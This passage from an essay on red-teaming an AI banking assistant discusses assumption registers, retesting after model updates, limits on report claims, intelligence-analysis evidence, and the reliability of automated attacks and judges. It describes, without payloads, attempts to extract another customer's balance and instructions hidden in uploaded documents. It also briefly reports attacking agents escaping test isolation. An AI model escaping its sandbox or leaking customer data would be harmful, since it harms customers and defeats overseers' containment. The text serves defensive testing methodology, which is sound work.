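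Sometimes every listed assumption holds up when checked, which means the team relied on one it never wrote down. For example, it may have assumed that the second made-up customer's account was active, when someone had created the record without activating it. The team adds this assumption to the register and checks whether any other tests used the same account.

A diagnosis can also change what testers can conclude about safety from a failed attack. If A2 is false, the account tool protected the second customer before an output filter could act. That is encouraging about the tool, but the attack didn't test the filter, which might fail the first time another tool returns the wrong record.

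### When an update reopens an entry

Suppose the supplier replaces the model on the fourth day, and the assistant goes from version 4.2 to version 4.3. Every closed entry still describes version 4.2 correctly, but the team has to decide which ones to carry over to version 4.3. It can check which component each entry depends on.

| What changed | Entries to reopen |
|---|---|
| Model | A4, A8, and A5 unless the software sets the limit on lookups |
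| System prompt | A4, A5 and A8 |
| Output filter | A3 and A8 |
| Account tool | A2 and A5 |
| Permission to add documents | A6 |
| Network or hosting | A1, and all testing stops until someone confirms it again |
| Anything in only one of the test copy and the live service | A7 |

The earlier evidence still counts when the team reopens an entry. Suppose the team had reached a probability of 0.95 for A3, and it thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the update also brought in a new filter arrangement, which would return the probability to 0.7. The new probability is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.7, or about 0.93. One quick check would probably be enough for A3. A8 depends much more directly on the model, so the old comparison between English and Spanish is worth little, and the team should run it again.

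The Japan AI Safety Institute names several changes after release that call for new red-teaming, including further training of the model, new security measures, changes to the system prompt, and changes in the outside world that make the system's data out of date. Red teams can also use this list during an engagement.

Noticing a change is harder. The Penetration Testing Execution Standard recommends a short daily meeting with the customer about plans, progress and problems, which gives the bank a regular chance to mention an update. But the bank may not know about an update its supplier hasn't announced. The team could also send the same 20 harmless questions each morning and compare the answers. The wording will vary anyway, but a sudden change in how often the assistant refuses or uses its tools would be a reason to ask the supplier about an update.

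The standard also advises adding 20 per cent to the estimated time to allow for interruptions. For a ten-day test, that adds two days, which the team could use to repeat its main tests if an update arrives.

Repairs are also updates, so the retest that OWASP calls for after the owner fixes a weakness should cover more than the original attack. If the bank adds an output filter to stop the assistant from revealing balances, A3 becomes false, and any earlier results that relied on the absence of a filter no longer apply.

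### What the report can claim

An open entry limits every conclusion that depends on it. Suppose the team made 300 varied attempts to obtain another customer's record, and all failed. The bank would like to be told that customers cannot see each other's records, but the register determines how much of that the team can say.

| Entry still open | What the team can report |
|---|---|
| A7: the test copy matches the live service | The attempts failed on the test copy of version 4.2 |
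| A8: guardrails work equally well in every language | The attempts failed in English and Spanish, the languages tested |
| A6: the assistant reads only documents written by bank staff | The attempts failed when testers used the chat, and nobody tested instructions hidden in documents |

Even with all three entries closed, 300 attempts without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of about 1 per cent for requests like those the team sent. OWASP similarly warns that a model can pass most automated tests and still be insecure, because it might fail others. It adds that failing doesn't necessarily mean a model is insecure, because the tests may have been designed for a different kind of model.

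A successful attack depends on fewer assumptions. If a tester obtained the second customer's balance, that result stands even if the team was wrong about filters or languages. A7 still matters. The team should report the weakness at once and say that it hasn't confirmed whether the live service shares it, because waiting to close A7 could leave real customers exposed.

The Japan AI Safety Institute has teams decide in advance how far to confirm an attack. They can show that it might succeed, provide evidence that it probably would, or carry it out. Their report should state which they did for each weakness. Otherwise, "An attacker could obtain balances" might mean that a tester obtained one, or only that someone found an outdated component with a known flaw.

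Open entries belong beside the conclusions they limit. A manager who reads "No tester obtained another customer's record" on the first page may never read in an appendix that nobody compared the test copy with the live service. Under the Japanese guide, the people involved review the report before it becomes final, and the team can send them its open entries with the draft. An engineer who sees that A7 limits the main conclusion may well set aside two hours to compare the configuration files.

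## Whether explicit assumption lists help

The argument for assumption mapping has four steps:

1. A red team's plan depends on beliefs that nobody has stated.
2. Writing a list brings some of those beliefs into the open.
3. Ranking the list directs the team's time to the beliefs that matter.
4. Correcting a false belief early leads to better findings.

Plans almost certainly depend on unstated beliefs. The bank team's short plan relied on at least eight, and RAND found eight implicit assumptions behind the Army's draft doctrine.

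The benefit of writing assumptions down is less clear. Anthropic wrote its false belief about internet access into the prompts for its own tests, and nobody caught the mistake before the tests ran. An assumption list would have helped only if it had led someone to test the connection.

Ranking can do harm as well as good, since a team that follows Ladino's grid closely may put off the check it most needs.

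Early correction helps only if the team can use the time it saves. The bank team still needs a good second plan if it learns on the first morning that the account tool ignores typed customer numbers. An assumption list also can't help if the system's owner doesn't want the findings. In *Organization Matters*, an outsourced tester recalls that managers first saw promotional value in his team's fabricated weather disasters, but later angrily ordered the team to stop attacking because they wanted the defenders to win.

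No data supports Ladino's claim in *Assumption Mapping* that untested assumptions, not weak techniques, cause most failures. Such data would be hard to collect because the two causes overlap. If a tester words a request clumsily and the assistant refuses, the technique was weak, but the tester also assumed it would work. Almost any failed attack could be attributed to an untested assumption in this way. Some attacks also fail because the target is secure, which is a useful result.

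### Evidence from intelligence analysis

The searches that found only one description of assumption mapping found no trials of it. They were not designed to find trials, so one may exist, perhaps under another name. The closest evidence comes from intelligence analysts.

In *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2016), Artner, Girven and Bruce reviewed what was known about step-by-step methods for analyzing intelligence problems. The key assumptions check is one of the most common. In interviews in 2014, they found no agency that routinely measured whether such techniques improved its analysis. Supporters relied largely on "face validity", the reasoning that a technique is probably worth using if it is designed to prevent a known error and seems to work. The case for assumption mapping rests on much the same reasoning.

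The few experiments in the review had mixed results.

| Technique | Published | Result | What it suggests for a red team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured hypothesis testing | 2000 | Accuracy improved markedly in one of two experiments and hardly changed in the other | Structure can help, but not reliably |
| Analysis of competing hypotheses, which compares the evidence with every explanation | 2004 | Confirmation bias fell only among people with no professional intelligence background | Experienced testers may gain the least |
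| Developing scenarios | 2005 | Predictions became less accurate in two experiments | Imagining failures in detail may distort estimates of how likely they are |
| Devil's advocacy, in which someone argues against the group's view | Several studies | People did not necessarily re-examine their assumptions, and some became more confident | A teammate who plays the sceptic may not be enough |

None of these experiments tested a key assumptions check, so they are only indirect evidence about lists. The 2004 result is the most worrying for red teams, because confirmation bias (favouring information that fits what one already believes) affects testers too. Ladino marked two assumptions as confirmed because of replies that had other explanations. But the 2004 participants worked alone, and supporters of structured techniques expect much of the benefit to come from group discussion.

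The scenario result matters less. Heuer and Pherson, who wrote a textbook on structured techniques, reply that intelligence agencies use scenarios to prepare for several futures, not to predict one. Similarly, a red team that imagines its engagement has failed is looking for things to check, although it should be careful about estimating probabilities straight afterwards.

The studies of devil's advocacy give reason for caution about assigning someone to disagree. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* describes how Israeli military intelligence set up a unit to challenge prevailing views after the 1973 Yom Kippur War, which had followed a unanimous judgement that Arab troop movements were no threat. But a teammate who has to invent objections may know nothing the others don't, so showing the list to a colleague from another engagement is probably more useful. The same paper recommends premortems before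 developers start building a model, but this recommendation is based on argument, not a trial.

Artner and colleagues also read 63 intelligence papers to see what structured techniques had contributed. Eighteen used or mentioned at least one such technique.

| Papers | Number read | Used or mentioned a technique |
|---|---|---|
| CIA assessments from two weeks in July 2014 | 29 | 6 |
| National Intelligence Council papers from July 2014 | 14 | 4 |
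| Defense Intelligence Agency and CIA papers from 2013 | 20 | 8 |

Papers that used the techniques generally covered a broader range of possible outcomes and distinguished more clearly between assumptions and judgements. The others tended to forecast that current trends would continue. But alternative scenarios were the most common technique, and a paper built around several scenarios will cover several outcomes almost by definition. Analysts who used the techniques may also have had more time or been more careful to begin with. The reviewers relied on their own judgement of quality and did not measure accuracy. They present the exercise as a pilot and warn against applying its results to intelligence papers in general.

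One CIA paper in the sample came close to an assumption register. It listed four assumptions behind a widely shared judgement and gave the evidence for and against each, the gaps in that evidence, and what would follow if the assumption were wrong. It also discussed whether each assumption had once been true but no longer was. An appendix gave the analysts' confidence in each, including dissenting views. The reviewers thought this worked well for specialists but would not suit a senior reader who wanted a single forecast. They also thought an explicit check would have improved a separate memo, which relied on a crucial assumption that was open to challenge.

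Red teams could benefit more than analysts because they can often find out whether they were right. Most of the papers that used structured techniques dealt with future events, so the analysts could question an assumption but not settle it. The bank team can settle A2, the assumption that the account tool accepts a typed customer number, by reading the code. But an attack will often expose a false assumption like A2 even if nobody wrote it down. A list should therefore help most with assumptions that an attack won't expose, such as A7, that the test copy matches the live service.

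Artner and colleagues recommend experiments that compare groups of analysts who use a technique with groups who don't. Red-teaming suits such experiments because the organisers can set the right answers in advance. They could build a test copy of the system with ten known weaknesses and give it a design document with a few errors. Half the teams would spend their first 20 minutes mapping assumptions, and all the teams would have the same total time. The organisers would then count the weaknesses each team found and the false statements in its report.

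Such a trial would need many teams. Suppose the number of weaknesses each team finds has a standard deviation of two, and mapping helps a team find one more on average. A common rule of thumb is that an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference requires 16 × (standard deviation ÷ difference)² teams in each group. That gives 64 teams per group, or 128 in total. If mapping helped teams find two more weaknesses on average, 32 teams in total would be enough. A single company is unlikely to have that many red teams, but a public competition might.

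### How red-teamers say they plan

Interviews are the main evidence about how AI red-teamers work, because much of the work is confidential and researchers can rarely watch it. None of the three interview studies below was designed to examine assumption lists.

The people Inie and colleagues interviewed in December 2022 and January 2023 mostly worked by trial and error. One compared it to "hacking at something with a machete" and described getting absorbed for an hour or two in something he hadn't meant to try. Apart from the professionals, most spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on each attack, so a 20-minute planning exercise could have taken longer than the attack. More than half had no structured way of tracking their prompts or results, and many thought they should have one. This gives some support for keeping a register, but not for ranking its entries.

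One interviewee guarded against overconfidence differently, by calling prompts "spells" and models "demons" to remind himself that he didn't understand what he was working with. This habit takes no extra work, but it doesn't help a team identify which belief to check.

The testers in *Organization Matters* planned more. One met with his team to design test plans, then set up the test environment before attacking. Another's team agreed each day on who would attack which area. At a social media company, four people each took an assigned list of keywords, and their discussions stayed within those lists. When asked whom they were trying to protect, the testers gave vague and inconsistent answers, ranging from teenagers to a shopping site's customers. These teams had divided up the work, but the interviews don't show them discussing what they believed about the target.

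Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 people who create or reuse collections of attack prompts. Fifteen were PhD students and only three came from industry. Twenty of the 22 treated red-teaming as a search through a huge space of possible prompts, and 19 worked only with single messages, not whole conversations. People who reused a collection usually adopted its definition of harm and rarely challenged it afterwards. In one exception, a participant removed 100 copyright prompts from a well-known collection because the labels didn't match his understanding of the law. He found this hidden assumption by examining individual entries, without any formal exercise.

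Students and hobbyists are easier to interview than company red teams, so these studies probably understate how much professionals plan. For example, Microsoft's team used a standard scheme for describing threats to guide its work on more than 100 products, according to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*. Published research looks less careful. Sinha and colleagues note criticism that jailbreak studies leave their threat models implicit and don't consider whether an attacker could find the same material with a web search. A study that skips this question assumes that the model's answer gives an attacker something new.

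### The cost in time

Many intelligence analysts consider structured techniques too slow, especially for work with short deadlines. Supporters reply that using them early saves time later, when colleagues edit and agree on the result. Artner and colleagues report both views but give no measurements.

The short exercise takes little of a red team's time. If three people spend 20 minutes each on it, that is one hour of work. It saves as much time as it takes if it spares one tester an eight-hour day in one engagement out of eight.

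Checking assumptions takes much longer than listing them. Confirming A2, A3 and A5 would take the bank team 12 hours, so the objection is stronger against a full register with a test for every entry. The team can answer it by listing many assumptions but checking only the preconditions, which it always has to confirm, and a few others. Someone planning a fifteen-minute attack on a sealed test copy may reasonably skip the exercise.

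### Lists that look complete

A neat table can make a team think it has covered everything. None of the bank team's eight entries covers how the team will decide whether an attack has succeeded, although every result depends on that. The table needs a ninth entry, A9: "The scoring method recognises another customer's data when it appears in a reply."

Alvarado Garcia and colleagues found a similar problem. One interviewee considered his collection of prompts representative because it covered every category in a published list of risks. This reasoning holds only if the list is complete, and the interviewees rarely questioned whether such lists were. A team using Ladino's four headings could make the same mistake.

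An incomplete list is harmful only if it makes the team more confident than it should be, because a team without a list would miss the same assumptions. If testers write their lists separately, the team can roughly estimate how many assumptions are missing. Suppose one tester writes down ten assumptions, another writes down eight, and four appear on both lists. The second tester found four of the first tester's ten, or 40 per cent. If her eight are also 40 per cent of all the assumptions, there are about 20 in total. The two testers found 14 between them, so about six are missing.

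This calculation assumes that the testers think independently and that every assumption is equally easy to notice. In practice, both testers will notice the obvious ones. This increases the overlap and makes the estimated total too low, so the team should treat six as a minimum.

### Relying on the owner's account

People tend to stay close to the first important information they receive, which psychologists call anchoring. A red team that first interviews the system's owner may adopt the owner's picture of the system and look for weaknesses only where the owner expects them. The testers who discussed only their assigned keywords may have had this problem. What a team hears at the start can also affect its results. Feffer and colleagues found that changing only the instructions changed how often simulated attackers succeeded.

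Labelling an answer "developer's statement" reminds the team to verify it, but doesn't help the team think of things the owner never mentioned. This objection applies to the order suggested earlier for the bank team, which puts the first map after questions and documents. Each tester could spend ten minutes writing a private list before the first meeting with the bank. One tester could also spend a morning using the assistant before reading the bank's description of it. This would take a few hours, but the team would be more likely to notice, for instance, that customers can upload documents.

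Refusing the owner's information would be a worse solution, because the team would avoid the owner's mistakes but have to make many more guesses of its own.

### Filling in the form for its own sake

Artner and colleagues warn that structured techniques are unlikely to help if they become "mechanical processes or box-checking exercises". This may have happened in many of the National Intelligence Council papers in their sample, which listed their key assumptions in an opening section but offered no alternative explanations. Readers could see what the analysts assumed, but not what would follow if those assumptions were wrong.

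*Organization Matters* uses research on organisations to explain how this can happen. When an organisation can't easily tell whether a safety practice works, it may focus on following the procedure and lose sight of the purpose. Red-teaming is vulnerable to this because finding no problems can mean either that the system is secure or that the team did poor work.

Never finding a false assumption is a warning sign. Suppose each list has eight independent assumptions, each with a 20 per cent chance of being false, and the team checks them all. All eight will be true about 17 per cent of the time, and this should happen in three engagements in a row only about once in 200 times. A team with that record is probably listing safe beliefs or accepting weak checks.

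A register can leave room for an expert's intuition, which some critics also complain that structured techniques exclude. Once the preconditions are confirmed, a tester can follow a hunch and record afterwards which assumption led to the result.

### Whether cheap automated attacks make lists unnecessary

Planning matters less if software can try thousands of attacks in an afternoon. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) reports a demonstration in which the builders of one such system used it to run 7,727 trials against Meta's Llama Scout model in about three hours, with a success rate of about 85 per cent. The bank team might reasonably skip a five-hour check of A2 if software could attack the account tool overnight.

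Automation weakens the case for ranking assumptions that an attack can test directly, but even software can't try everything. A vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 10³⁰ different ten-word messages, most of them nonsense, and a real attack may take several messages, so somebody has to choose what the software tries. The demonstration covered 68 goals, and its builders argue that automation should free people to concentrate on what to probe.

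Current tools may also miss the parts of the system that matter most. In 2025, Sinha and colleagues found that tools for attacking AI concentrated on the model and ignored much of the software around it. The bank's account tool is part of that software. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends human testers for attacks that take several steps or depend on context, because automated tools tend to miss them. Of the 15 red-teamers in *Organization Matters*, 11 had high hopes for automation but held back from using the available tools. They may since have changed their minds because of better tools.

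The table shows what a large number of automated attempts could tell the bank team.

| Assumption | What thousands of attempts can show |
|---|---|
| A2, A3 and A5: the attack on the account tool can work | One success proves all three for that attempt, but failures don't show which is false |
| A8: guardrails work equally well in every supported language | A useful comparison, if the scoring works equally well in each language |
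| A4: refusals come from the model | Very little, because a filter could produce the same refusals |
| A6: the assistant reads only documents written by bank staff | Very little, because the answer depends on who has permission to add documents |
| A1: the test copy is isolated | Nothing that the team could safely learn this way |
| A7: the test copy matches the live service | Nothing, if every attempt uses the test copy |
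| A9: the scoring method recognises leaked data | Nothing, because it can repeat the same mistake every time |

Isolation is more likely to fail as the number of attempts grows, because each run gives an attacking agent another chance to find a way out, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. A mistake can affect many outside systems before anyone notices.

A difference between the test copy and the live service affects all the results. If the test copy has a filter that the live service lacks, 10,000 failed attacks give the team no more evidence about the live service's protection than 100 would. If the bank allows it, the team can automate a check that sends the same harmless questions to both systems and compares the replies. But this check would miss a filter that reacts only to attacks, so an engineer still needs to compare the settings.

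Assumptions about scoring are the easiest of these to overlook. People can't read thousands of replies, so another AI model or a simple program usually judges them. One person interviewed by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues had helped run a competition that produced more than two million chats. Other interviewees were unsure what should count as success, for example when a model refused at first and then gave a harmful answer, or gave dangerous-sounding instructions that wouldn't work. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) cites an earlier comparison of the literature that similarly found that AI red teams measure their results inconsistently.

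Even a fairly accurate judge can produce misleading totals. Suppose the assistant leaks another customer's data once in every 1,000 attempts. The judge catches 90 per cent of leaks but also flags 2 per cent of harmless replies. In 10,000 attempts, it will flag nine of the ten leaks and about 200 harmless replies, so only about 4 per cent of the flagged replies are real leaks. Running 100,000 attempts would produce ten times as many of each but leave the percentage the same.

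People can correct the judge's false alarms by reading the flagged replies, but they won't see the leaks it missed. Suppose a made-up customer has a balance of £4,312.07 and the judge searches for that exact figure. If the assistant replies that the customer has "a little over £4,300", the judge will record a failed attack every time. The team can check assumption A9 before attacking anything by writing 20 replies that leak a balance in different ways and 20 that don't, then giving all 40 to the judge.
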